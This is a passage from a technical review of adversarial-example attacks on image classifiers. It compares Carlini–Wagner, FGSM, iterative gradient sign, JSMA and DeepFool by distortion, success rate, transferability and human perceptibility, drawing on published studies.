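CW-L0 starts by letting CW-L2 change every pixel. It then estimates each pixel's contribution to the result by multiplying the pixel's change by the gradient of f at the adversarial image. It resets the pixel that contributed least to its original value, freezes it, and runs CW-L2 again on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution to save time. It repeats this until CW-L2 can no longer reach the target, then returns the last successful result. Ranking pixels by the size of their change alone gave L0 distances 1.5 times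 as high. JSMA instead starts with no changed pixels and adds them two at a time. CW-L0 can also give a pixel any shade, whereas JSMA sets each pixel it changes to fully black or fully white. CW-L0 still may not find the smallest possible set of pixels, because one that it freezes early might have been useful in a combination it never tried.

L∞ depends only on the largest change, which creates a problem for CW-L∞. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, a penalty on the largest change reduces the first but doesn't stop the second from growing, so the two can alternate as the largest without either shrinking much. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ by the amount it exceeds τ, so the search reduces both changes at once. The threshold starts at 1. Whenever the search finds an adversarial example with all its changes below τ, it multiplies τ by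 0.9 and tries again. It stops when it can't get every change below the threshold.

When testing different objectives, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of the constant c per attack and took 10,000 gradient steps for each value, for a total of 200,000 gradient computations, while FGSM needs only one.

### Many small steps

Iterative gradient sign is a much cheaper improvement on FGSM. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced it while testing whether adversarial examples still work after someone prints and photographs them. The attack starts from the original image, x₀ = x, and repeats

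xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₙ, y)))

where Clip brings every pixel back to within ε of its original value and inside the valid range. For a targeted attack, the sign is reversed and the loss is that of the target label, as in FGSM.

For pixel values from 0 to 255, Kurakin and colleagues set the step size α to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. With ε = 16, that gives 20 steps. A pixel that moves in the same direction every time reaches its limit after 16 steps, and the four extra steps allow a pixel that moves the wrong way twice to reach it too.

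The four-pixel image from the discussion of linearity shows why smaller steps help. Its gradient was (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, −0.4) at the start and (1.5, 0.8, −0.7, −1.0) halfway along the FGSM step. If ε = 0.1 and the gradient stays constant within each half, FGSM and iterative gradient sign with two steps both gain 0.06 in the first half. In the second half, FGSM uses the old signs and gains another 0.05, for a total of 0.11. Iterative gradient sign recomputes the signs and gains another 0.20, for a total of 0.26. Its second step also returns the second and third pixels to their original values, so it changes only two pixels overall.

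Kurakin and colleagues compared two untargeted attacks, FGSM and iterative gradient sign, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved Inception v3's accuracy at ε = 2/255, the smallest value they tried. Accuracy then stayed at about the same level up to ε = 32/255 and fell towards zero only as ε approached 128/255, where people can't recognise the photographs either. Below about 48/255, iterative gradient sign fooled the network more often, so choosing a better direction helped more than taking a longer step in FGSM's direction.

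### Results on digits and small photographs

The figures in the two tables below are averages over successful attacks. Success rates below 100% are given in brackets.

**MNIST**

| Attack | Distance | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW-L0 | L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| JSMA-Z | L0 | 20 | 56 | 180 (98%) |
| JSMA-F | L0 | 17 | 45 | 100 |
| CW-L2 | L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
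| DeepFool | L2 | 2.11 | – | – |
| CW-L∞ | L∞ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| FGSM | L∞ | 0.22 | 0.26 (42%) | none (0%) |
| Iterative gradient sign | L∞ | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

**CIFAR-10**

| Attack | Distance | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW-L0 | L0 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| JSMA-Z | L0 | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| JSMA-F | L0 | 25 | 110 | 240 |
| CW-L2 | L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
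| DeepFool | L2 | 0.85 | – | – |
| CW-L∞ | L∞ | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| FGSM | L∞ | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) |
| Iterative gradient sign | L∞ | 0.0078 | 0.014 | 0.023 |

With a random target on MNIST, JSMA on the logits changes 56 pixels, or 7% of the image, while CW-L0 changes 16, or 2%. JSMA changes 2.4 times as many pixels as CW-L0 for the easiest target and 5.5 times as many for the hardest. The ratio would be expected to grow because JSMA is a greedy search that never reverses a choice, so a longer search gives it more chances to choose badly. Papernot and colleagues reported only 32 pixels for JSMA, but they attacked a different network and stopped after 112 pixels, which kept successes that needed more changes out of their average.

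JSMA almost always succeeds here, but that is less impressive because the size of its changes has no limit. The average successful attack on the hardest target changes 180 pixels, nearly a quarter of the digit image, and its success is little evidence that anyone could still read the digit.

With a random target on MNIST, FGSM succeeded on only 42% of the digits, while iterative gradient sign and CW-L∞ succeeded on all of them. On the remaining 58%, no step of any length along FGSM's direction produced the target label. FGSM's average distortion was 0.26, compared with 0.19 for iterative gradient sign and 0.16 for CW-L∞, but its average leaves out the failed attempts, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. FGSM has no finite median here because more than half of its attempts failed. With the hardest target, it never succeeded.

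Most of the difference comes from recomputing the gradient. Iterative gradient sign raises the success rate from FGSM's 42% to 100%, while CW-L∞ lowers the average distance by a further 16%. So a network that resists FGSM may well fail against the same method applied in smaller steps, even without a more elaborate objective.

Carlini and Wagner write that their attacks find closer adversarial examples than earlier ones for every distance and dataset, but their results contain an exception. On CIFAR-10 with the easiest target, iterative gradient sign averages 0.0078 and CW-L∞ averages 0.0092, which is 18% more. Since τ falls by a tenth at a time, CW-L∞ can stop somewhat above the smallest distance it could reach. Rounding may also matter, because the averages differ by only about a third of one step in an 8-bit image. Two sentences after the claim, Carlini and Wagner describe their L∞ attack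 as comparable in quality to earlier work but with a higher success rate, which fits the results better.

The CIFAR-10 averages include images that the network already mislabels, for which the easiest target needs no change, so they understate the change needed for correctly labelled images. If a fifth of the 1,000 images were already mislabelled, the CW-L0 average for the rest would be about 7.4 pixels instead of 5.9. The ratios between attacks would hardly change, since every attack's average includes the same mislabelled images.

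The L2 distances for MNIST, which are 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60 for the three kinds of target, also disagree with the paper's earlier tests of objectives, where the logit-based objective averaged 1.94, 3.47 and 6.03. The paper calls the earlier figures L2 distances and doesn't explain the difference, but they may be squared distances, since squaring the later figures gives 1.85, 3.10 and 6.76.

### Results on ImageNet

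| Attack | Distance | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW-L0 | L0 | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| JSMA, both versions | L0 | scored 0% | scored 0% | scored 0% |
| CW-L2 | L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| DeepFool | L2 | 0.91 | – | – |
| CW-L∞ | L∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| FGSM | L∞ | 0.004 | 0.064 (2%) | none (0%) |
| Iterative gradient sign | L∞ | 0.004 | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |

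JSMA has zeros only because its pair search needed too much computation to run on images of this size. Few-pixel attacks on Inception v3 are possible with CW-L0. With a random target, it changes 410 pixels, about 25 times as many as on a digit. The photographs have 114 times as many pixels as the digits, so this is a smaller share of the image (0.46% against 2%).

When any wrong label counts as a success, FGSM ties with the best attacks at a change of 0.004, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Once an attack succeeds at that size on almost every photograph, a better attack can't improve on it, so the result doesn't distinguish good attacks from poor ones, though it does show how little robustness Inception v3 had.

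FGSM's perfect score also seems to conflict with Kurakin and colleagues' finding that a step twice as large only halved the same network's accuracy, but the number of attempts probably explains the difference. Kurakin and colleagues took one step per image, away from the correct label. Carlini and Wagner estimated the easiest case by sampling 100 target labels, each of which gave FGSM a different direction, and keeping the best result, so the attack could score well even if it was unreliable in any one direction.

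A random target removes this advantage, and FGSM's success rate falls to 2%. Its successful attacks needed an average change of 0.064, about ten times that of CW-L∞, which always succeeded. Iterative gradient sign succeeded 99% of the time with an average change of 0.01. FGSM has to raise one chosen class above 999 others in a single step, and the gradient at the original image evidently contains too little information for that.

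Carlini and Wagner also say that CW-L∞ can give a photograph any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. Their averages don't support this for every photograph. The mean change is 0.006 with a random target, or about 1.5 times the smallest possible step, and about 2.5 times that step with the hardest target.

### Why there are no run times

Carlini and Wagner say attack speed matters because a slow enough attack would be useless to an attacker and because a defender may want to run the attack repeatedly during training. The paper gives no exact run times, but they found that no attack took more than a few minutes per image, which they considered fast enough for an attacker to use.

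Carlini and Wagner did not report exact running times because they thought the figures would mislead. Their FGSM code ran in parallel, but their JSMA code did not. Their CW-L2 code attacked hundreds of images at once on a graphics processor, which made it 10 to 100 times faster, but they did not parallelize CW-L0 or CW-L∞. Differences in running time would therefore have partly reflected how much effort went into programming each attack, and they considered an unfair comparison worse than none.

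Carlini and Wagner report that their L2 and L∞ attacks were typically about 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks, but only about 10 times slower than iterative gradient sign. Given the distances above, the speed of iterative gradient sign is worth the larger changes it makes to the image. On MNIST with a random target, CW-L∞ takes ten times as long to reduce the average change from 0.19 to 0.16.

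Cinà and colleagues compare attacks by counting passes through the network, which avoids some of the problems with measuring time in seconds. The count still depends on the code, because they found that some implementations of a Carlini and Wagner attack compute the gradients of two logits separately, using two backward passes where one would do. When they allowed every attack 2,000 passes on each CIFAR-10 image, iterative gradient sign came much closer to the smallest known L∞ distances than CW-L∞, which did about as well as FGSM. The 2016 ranking therefore holds for an attacker with plenty of time and well-tuned code, but may not hold when computation is tightly limited.

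### A second measurement of the excess

DeepFool gives an independent estimate of how much FGSM overshoots. At each step it treats the classifier as linear and finds the nearest point at which another class would overtake the current one. It moves the image to that point, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that this usually takes fewer than three steps.

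In its L∞ version, DeepFool moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction of a sign, as FGSM does, but it calculates the amount:

step size = (lead of the current class over class k) / (L1 norm of the gradient of that lead)

Suppose a class leads by 0.06 and the gradient of its lead is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, −0.4), whose L1 norm is 1.2. Changing each pixel by 0.05 against the sign of its gradient removes the lead exactly. DeepFool does this calculation for every other class and moves toward the one that requires the smallest step. FGSM does not calculate the step size, and an ε of 0.1 would be twice what this image needs.

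Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the two attacks on four networks. The figures are L∞ distances as a share of the largest value in the image.

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.10 | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.8 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 3.0 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 1.9 |

FGSM's changes are two to three times as large as DeepFool's, but part of this excess comes from how ε was chosen. DeepFool finds a separate distance for each image. For FGSM, the comparison used one ε for the whole dataset, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of images, so easily fooled images were changed far more than necessary. Suppose the true smallest distances were spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. An attack that found the smallest distance for each image would average 0.10, but a single ε would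 have to be 0.18 to cover 90% of images, which is 1.8 times as large even if FGSM's direction were perfect.

Carlini and Wagner chose ε separately for each image and used the easiest target class. FGSM's average distortion was then 1.7 times that of CW-L∞ on MNIST and 1.9 times that of iterative gradient sign on CIFAR-10. These ratios better estimate how much FGSM loses through its direction alone, although the networks differ.

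The gap looks much wider under L2. FGSM's average change was about five times DeepFool's on most of the small networks and 25 times on GoogLeNet. This is weaker evidence against FGSM, because it was never meant to keep L2 small. DeepFool was slower, taking 110 milliseconds to FGSM's 20 for LeNet on MNIST and 800 to FGSM's 80 for GoogLeNet.

### From distances to robustness

These comparisons are relevant to robustness because a successful attack on an image x gives only an upper bound on d*(x), the distance from x to the nearest adversarial example, and a failed attack gives no bound.

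A researcher who reports the distances found by one attack as a network's robustness can therefore only overestimate it. To fool the MNIST network with a random target, JSMA-Z changes 56 pixels and CW-L0 changes 16. As a measure of robustness, the JSMA-Z figure is too high by a factor of at least 3.5, and the true factor may be larger because CW-L0 also gives only an upper bound. Running several attacks and keeping the smallest distance for each image can only tighten the bound. On CIFAR-10 with the easiest target, keeping the smaller of the CW-L∞ and iterative gradient sign distances for each image gives an average of at most 0.0078.

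Fixed-budget attacks can also overestimate a classifier's robustness, because an image on which FGSM fails at some ε may still have an adversarial example within ε.

Computing d* exactly would avoid the problem, but it is hard. Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. Exact methods do work on very small networks, where researchers can use them to measure how loose the bounds from attacks are.

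Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, tested the CW attack on a digit classifier with three layers of 24 units. They attacked 10 digits, targeting all nine wrong labels for each, then used a program called Reluplex to search for closer adversarial examples. Reluplex can prove that no adversarial example exists within a given distance, so they could find the true minimum to within 0.001. It finished on 38 of the 90 cases for the L∞ distance. In these cases, the attack's adversarial examples were at an average distance of 0.042, and the true minimum averaged 0.038. On average the minimum was 11.6% smaller, but in many cases it was 30 or 40% smaller. The attack had typically started in the wrong direction and ended at a nearby solution that no small adjustment could improve. Starting from random points nearby didn't help much.

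A pool of attacks gives a better estimate of the smallest adversarial distance. Marro and Lombardi ran FGSM, iterative gradient sign, DeepFool, a Carlini and Wagner attack and three other methods on about 2,250 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, kept the closest result for each image, and compared it with the exact L∞ distance. The pool overestimated the distance by an average of 4% on MNIST and 2% on CIFAR-10. Removing FGSM and random noise from the pool barely changed how well it predicted the exact distances. The networks had at most about 80,000 weights, and the comparison leaves out the 12 to 16% of cases where the exact method couldn't prove a minimum, so the pool may overestimate by more on larger networks.

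Another option is to bound d* from below by proving that no adversarial example lies within some smaller distance. The true distance then lies between the two bounds. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) tried this on ten MNIST digits, with upper bounds from projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative of iterative gradient sign. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the upper bounds were 1.5 to 5 times as large as the lower ones. Given the results with exact methods, most of that gap is probably due to weak proofs, not a weak attack.

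Even good attacks fail more often when the nearest adversarial example is close to the perturbation limit ε. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), PGD nearly always succeeded on images whose exact minimum adversarial distance was small, but its success rate dropped sharply as that distance approached ε. At ε = 0.1, for example, it would easily find an adversarial example at a distance of 0.03 but might miss one at 0.098. The paper notes that someone could exploit this by training a network so that as many adversarial examples as possible lie just inside the limit, which would make the network look robust under attack while it was still vulnerable.

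Loose bounds do less harm when comparing two networks, if they are equally loose on both. Carlini and colleagues trained a second copy of their small classifier on adversarial examples and compared the two networks on the 35 cases that Reluplex had solved for both. The average distance found by the CW attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, and the average true minimum rose from 0.039 to 0.165. By either measure, the second network withstands changes a little over four times as large, so the attack gave an accurate estimate of the improvement even though its distances were too high.

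A weak attack can't be trusted to measure whether training has made a network more robust, because the training may affect the attack more than it affects the network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues continued training a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and measured its robustness after each pass through the data, once with DeepFool and once with FGSM. The FGSM measurements exaggerated the effect of the training. After the first pass, DeepFool showed that the network had become less robust, but FGSM did not detect the loss.

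## Both attacks measured on the same networks

Three studies ran both FGSM and a form of JSMA on the same networks and compared them using at least one shared distance, which Carlini and Wagner did not do.

### The Taylor version of JSMA against FGSM

Combey and colleagues compared FGSM with the non-targeted form of their Taylor attack, which weights rival classes by probability and accounts for how much each pixel's value can still increase. They removed the cap on the number of pixels the Taylor attack could change. For FGSM, they tried several values of ε on each dataset and kept the best result.

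| Images | Attack | Success | Mean L1 | Mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Taylor JSMA | 100% | 13.58 | 3.49 |
| MNIST | FGSM, ε = 0.75 | 93.2% | 227.21 | 12.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | Taylor JSMA | 100% | 13.33 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 88.2% | 150.85 | 2.74 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | Taylor JSMA | 100% | 15.01 | 2.88 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | FGSM, ε = 0.9 | 99.5% | 1,522.31 | 32.54 |

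They conclude that the Taylor attack does better on success rate, L0, L1 and L2, and that FGSM is ahead only on L∞ and speed. However, FGSM has the smaller L2 in their own CIFAR-10 results. The results on the other two datasets are a poor test of FGSM because the ε values are far too large.

Both values exceed 0.5, which is enough to turn any image grey. At 0.75, FGSM can darken a white pen stroke to 0.25 and brighten the black background to 0.75, which would produce something like a photographic negative of the digit. At 0.9, hardly any of the original has to remain, because any pixel above 0.1 that FGSM raises ends up at 1, and any pixel below 0.9 that it lowers ends up at 0.

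The traffic-sign distances suggest that this happened. Pushing a value v all the way up changes it by 1 − v, and pushing it all the way down changes it by v. If the two directions are equally likely, the average change is 0.5 for any v. The measured average is 1,522.31 / 3,072 = 0.496. The 99.5% success rate therefore mostly reflects how the network labels patterns of saturated colour, and is weak evidence about its robustness to small changes.

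Without clipping, FGSM would move an image with n values by an L1 distance of εn and an L2 distance of ε√n. Comparing these with the measured distances shows how much clipping occurred.

| Images | εn | Measured L1 | ε√n | Measured L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 588 | 227 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 154 | 151 | 2.77 | 2.74 |
| GTSRB | 2,765 | 1,522 | 49.9 | 32.5 |

On CIFAR-10 the measured and unclipped distances agree to within 2%, so the chosen ε almost entirely determines FGSM's L2 distance. On MNIST the measured L1 distance is 39% of the unclipped value, because most pixels start near black or white and many of the steps would push them out of range.

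The MNIST figures also give a rough estimate of FGSM's distances at smaller steps. A black pixel that FGSM tries to darken stays black at any ε, so the same pixels should change at every ε and the distances should shrink in proportion to it. At ε = 0.25, the L2 distance would be about 4.3 and the L1 distance about 76. FGSM would tie with the Taylor attack under L2 at an ε of about 0.20. Most of the L2 gap on digits therefore comes from using ε = 0.75, although the L1 gap would still be more than fivefold at 0.25. Combey and colleagues don't report how often FGSM succeeded at these smaller steps.

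CIFAR-10 is the only fair test of the three. FGSM changes each pixel value there by at most 13 of the 255 levels in an image file. Its L2 distance is 6% smaller than the Taylor attack's, but its L1 distance is 11 times as large. It fails on 11.8% of the images. As in the DeepFool comparison, using a single ε for every image makes FGSM's L2 distance larger than necessary.

### Seconds, success rates and distances together

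*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) tests a defence against both attacks and reports their running times, which the previous comparison lacks. It uses the CleverHans implementations on the first 100 images in each dataset that the network classified correctly. FGSM could produce any wrong label, but JSMA had to produce a specific one, either the next class in numerical order or the class to which the network gave the lowest probability.

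| Images | Attack | Seconds per image | Success | Confidence | L∞ | L2 | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 0.002 | 46% | 93.9% | 0.302 | 5.91 | 56.0% |
| MNIST | JSMA, next class | 0.8 | 71% | 74.5% | 1.000 | 4.33 | 4.7% |
| MNIST | JSMA, least likely class | 1.0 | 48% | 74.8% | 1.000 | 4.57 | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.02 | 85% | 84.9% | 0.016 | 0.86 | 99.7% |
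| CIFAR-10 | JSMA, next class | 8.4 | 100% | 43.3% | 0.896 | 4.95 | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | JSMA, least likely class | 13.6 | 98% | 39.8% | 0.904 | 5.49 | 9.8% |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 0.02 | 99% | 64.0% | 0.008 | 3.01 | 99.4% |

JSMA took 400 to 680 times as long as FGSM. On ImageNet it needed more than the machine's 64 GiB of memory, so Xu and colleagues have no JSMA results for that dataset. JSMA was still much faster than Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, which took 69 seconds per digit and 367 seconds per CIFAR-10 photograph when the target was the next class.

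On MNIST, JSMA got images classified as the next class more often than FGSM got them classified as any wrong class, even though JSMA had the harder task. This doesn't show that JSMA is the stronger attack in general, because the limits on the two attacks aren't equivalent. FGSM fooled this digit network about half as often as it fooled Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network, even with a slightly larger ε.

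Measured by L2, JSMA makes the smaller change to a digit, but on a photograph FGSM's change is less than a fifth the size of JSMA's. Combey and colleagues found nearly equal L2 for the two attacks on the same kind of photograph. Much of the disagreement comes from ε, which was 0.05 in their experiment and 0.016 here. Since L2 is close to ε√n when there is little clipping, the smaller ε alone makes FGSM's L2 about three times smaller here. JSMA's L2 is also larger here, probably in part because it had to reach a chosen label.

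FGSM succeeded almost as often with the smaller ε, on 85% of the images here compared with 88.2% in the other experiment. But the networks were different, and the one that Xu and colleagues attacked was more accurate, classifying 94.8% of ordinary images correctly compared with 83.8% for the other.

The confidence column shows that the attacks also differ in how confident the network is in its wrong label, which none of the distances measures. JSMA stops as soon as the target class has the highest score, so the network gives its wrong label a probability of only about 40% on CIFAR-10. FGSM takes its whole step even if half of it would have been enough, and the network is then 85% confident on average. An attacker who needs high confidence in the wrong label would have to let JSMA run longer and change more pixels.

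### Filters that undo one kind of change

Xu and colleagues then passed the attacked images through simple filters before the network labelled them. One filter reduces the number of shades. With a single bit per pixel, it turns values below 0.5 black and the rest white, which restores a black pixel that FGSM has raised to 0.3 but not one that JSMA has turned white.

The other filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. In a 3 × 3 window with one white dot on a black background, eight of the nine values are black, so the dot disappears. The centre would stay white only if at least five pixels in the window were white.

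The figures below are the network's accuracy on the attacked images, including those on which the attack failed.

| Images | Filter | FGSM | JSMA, next class | JSMA, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 54% | 27% | 40% |
| MNIST | 1 bit per pixel | 92% | 50% | 49% |
| MNIST | 3 × 3 median | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 bits per colour | 21% | 23% | 20% |
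| CIFAR-10 | 2 × 2 median | 38% | 84% | 76% |

On digits, each filter works well against one attack but much less well against the other. On photographs, the median filter removes most of JSMA's effect. Neither filter restores many of the labels that FGSM changed on photographs.

JSMA's low confidence may partly explain why its photographs are so easy to repair, since a small change should be enough to restore the right label, but it can't be the whole reason. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack produced mistakes with 98% confidence on the same network, and the median filter still restored the correct label on 88% of those images. The filter can evidently undo changes to isolated pixels even when the network assigns high confidence to the wrong label.

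Xu and colleagues also built a detector that compares the network's probabilities before and after filtering an image and flags large differences, with a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the best combination of filters caught 83.7% of the successful JSMA images aimed at the next class and 88.5% of those aimed at the least likely class, but only 20.8% of the successful FGSM images. On MNIST, the detector caught all the successful images from both attacks. These attacks weren't designed to get past the filters, so the figures don't show how well an attacker who knew about them would do.

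### Attacks prepared on a substitute network

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used both algorithms for black-box attacks through a substitute network in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Their attacker sees only the target network's label for each image. The attacker starts with 150 images of digits and trains a substitute on the target's labels for them. The attacker then changes each image by a small step according to the sign of the substitute's derivatives, gets the target's labels for the new images, and trains the substitute again. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial images made using the substitute that the target mislabels.

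The comparison fixed the average change per pixel, which is equivalent to fixing the L1 norm of the perturbation. FGSM with ε = 0.4 moves every pixel by 0.4, and JSMA matches this by changing 40% of the pixels by 1. JSMA also had to change its full share of pixels rather than stop as soon as it fooled the substitute, because an image that only just fools the substitute may not fool the target.

With ε = 0.4, FGSM's transfer rate ranged from 43.5% to 75.7% across nine substitutes and averaged 59.7%. JSMA's rate averaged 14.7% when it changed 7.14% of the pixels and 55.5% when it changed 28.57%. Papernot and colleagues found the two algorithms comparable at equal L1 norm, with FGSM transferring better from some substitutes and JSMA from others. Reducing JSMA's change per pixel from 1 to 0.7 roughly halved its transfer rate because it could not change extra pixels to compensate.

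But the matched L1 distances are nominal, because the formula ignores clipping. FGSM's actual L1 distance on MNIST was 39% of the nominal value in the comparison by Combey and colleagues, and FGSM changed only 56% of the pixels in the one by Xu and colleagues. If clipping was similar here, FGSM at ε = 0.4 had an actual L1 distance of roughly 120 to 175. JSMA's would be close to 312 if it mostly whitened black pixels. FGSM may therefore have achieved a similar transfer rate with about half the actual L1 distance.

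Both budgets are also very large. Papernot and colleagues advise against an ε above 0.4 to keep the changes hard for people to distinguish, but 0.4 takes a black background most of the way to mid-grey. Changing 40% of the pixels is well past the share at which people in the 2015 study of JSMA began to misread many digits. The two kinds of image also differ in legibility at equal L1. With an ε of 0.4, white ink stays at 0.6 or above and the background at 0.4 or below, so the strokes remain brighter, whereas JSMA's new white pixels are as bright as the ink.

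"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" used only FGSM, with ε = 0.3, in its attacks on commercial services. The services mislabelled 84.24% of the altered digits at MetaMind, 96.19% at Amazon and 88.94% at Google. The paper describes FGSM as suited to making many examples quickly with relatively large changes, and JSMA as making smaller changes but needing more computation. That description fits the L0 and L1 distances, but not the L2 distances on CIFAR-10.

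Sparse changes can transfer on other images while altering a much smaller share of the values. Combey and colleagues trained a substitute for their traffic-sign network and attacked the substitute with the softmax form of the non-targeted Taylor attack. Changing 1% of the values fooled the original network on 50.3% of the signs, and changing 5% fooled it on 77.2%. They didn't run FGSM in that experiment.

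### Whether robustness carries over between distances

A network could resist one of these attacks and still be vulnerable to the other. Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with two attacks of their own, one limited by L0 and the other by L∞. Both use an evolutionary search that tries many changes and keeps the ones that most reduce the network's confidence in the correct label. Neither attack uses gradients, so a network can't defeat them merely by having gradients that are useless to an attacker.

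The table shows the success rates of both attacks on 100 random images. The limits are the number of pixels that may change and the amount any value may change, on a scale of 255.

| Network | 3 pixels | 10 pixels | 3 levels | 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 52% | 85% | 71% | 83% |
| ResNet, adversarially trained | 52% | 86% | 12% | 57% |
| CapsNet | 37% | 57% | 34% | 97% |
| AllConv | 31% | 77% | 70% | 75% |

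Adversarial training greatly reduced the success of the L∞ attack but had no measurable effect on the few-pixel attack. The training examples came from projected gradient descent, which limits L∞, so the network learned to resist only the kind of change it was trained on. Testing it with FGSM alone would miss its weakness to few-pixel changes. By contrast, CapsNet, which has an unusual architecture, is the hardest of these networks to fool by changing ten pixels and the easiest to fool by changing every value by up to ten levels.

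The two kinds of robustness are still related. Kotyan and Vargas also summarised each network's resistance over limits up to 127 as the area under a curve. CapsNet ranks first of seven networks under L0 and fourth under L∞. The other six rank in the same order under both distances, from AllConv at the top to LeNet at the bottom. Among conventional networks with ordinary training, the ranking under one distance therefore predicted the ranking under the other quite well. It was no longer a good predictor when the training or the architecture favoured one distance.

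The two attacks may succeed on different images even when their success rates are similar. At a limit of ten, the rates for the ordinary ResNet differ by only two percentage points, but for about 17% of the images just one of the attacks succeeded. Some of those images may have been vulnerable to both, since a random search can miss an adversarial example. The success rate also depended on the search algorithm. At a limit of one level, the evolutionary algorithm that Kotyan and Vargas adopted fooled the same network on 33% of images, while another fooled it on 5%.

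They also ran the fast gradient method with a limit of 8 levels, and it fooled ResNet on 52% of images. Their own L∞ attack reached 74% on the same set with a limit of only 3 levels. As in Carlini and Wagner's comparison, a single gradient step did poorly even in L∞, the distance it was designed for. They didn't run JSMA, so the L0 results show how vulnerable the networks are to sparse changes, but not how much of that vulnerability JSMA would reveal.

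Most of the differences between the two kinds of attack disappeared when adversarial examples were passed from one network to another. The few-pixel examples transferred somewhat less well than most of the L∞ examples, which suggests that the best pixels to change depend more on the particular network.

### Which kind of change people notice

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* measured when people first notice different changes to the same photograph. Participants started from the original and pressed a key to strengthen a change until they could just notice a difference. The analysis covers the 42 people who passed every attention check.

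In a photograph of a panda, people noticed a change in the FGSM direction at a median L1 distance of 1,068,581, on a scale where white is 255. They noticed a change to 96 scattered pixels at 8,928, which is 120 times smaller. The ranking reverses under L∞. Dividing each L1 distance by the number of values changed shows that FGSM had moved each value by about 4 levels, while the colour values of the scattered pixels had each moved by 31.

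On ImageNet, Xu and colleagues ran FGSM with a change of 2 levels, which is below the median participant's threshold of 4 for noticing it. JSMA normally sets a colour to its maximum, which raises a mid-grey pixel by 127 levels, about four times the threshold for the scattered pixels. On photographs, then, FGSM at a small ε is probably harder to see than a full-strength change to about a hundred pixels. This evidence is indirect because the scattered pixels were chosen at random, not by JSMA. The participants also knew that a change was coming and could go back to the original, which a real viewer often can't.

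A change to very few pixels can go unnoticed even when it is strong. Many participants gave up without noticing anything when one colour value of a single pixel changed by 128 levels. Visibility also depends on where the changes are. When 288 red values were changed in a photograph of a cat, people noticed at a median of 62 levels if the values were scattered, but at 37 levels if they were around the eyes. Both changes have the same L0, and at any given strength they also have the same L1, L2 and L∞, so no Lp distance can explain the difference.

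*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) compares example images and reaches a similar conclusion about sparse attacks. Limiting L0 alone produced the sparsest changes, but also the easiest to recognise. Limiting the strength of each change to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 or 0.05 on ImageNet helped, but some pixels still stood out from their neighbours or from a plain background. Another version of the attack, which only makes changes where they are hard to see, produced changes that the paper describes as both sparse and imperceptible. JSMA's changes are therefore visible partly because it alters pixels in full-strength steps without accounting for their surroundings, and not simply because it changes few pixels.

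Digits are a different case, because people can plainly see a change and still read the digit. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) compares real MNIST digits that lie close together but have different labels. One 7 and one 9 differ by 3.21 in L2 and 19.9 in L1. The Taylor attack's average L2 of 3.49 and the estimated 4.3 for FGSM at ε = 0.25 are both larger than 3.21, so L2 isn't enough to distinguish an attack on a 7 from a real change of digit. L∞ works better for FGSM, because the two digits differ by 0.996 at some pixel, while FGSM at this ε changes no pixel by more than 0.25.

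Goodfellow uses such examples to argue for L∞, but acknowledges that L0 and L1 can do better in other cases. JSMA is one of them, because its L∞ of 1 is as large as the difference between two real digits, yet participants in the 2015 study still read most of the attacked digits correctly. Researchers have not settled on a replacement for these distances. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that sparsity and smoothness are both common goals for attacks meant to escape notice, and describes the relation between pixel distances and human perception as "not straightforward".

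## Two defences under which the attacks fail and the network stays vulnerable

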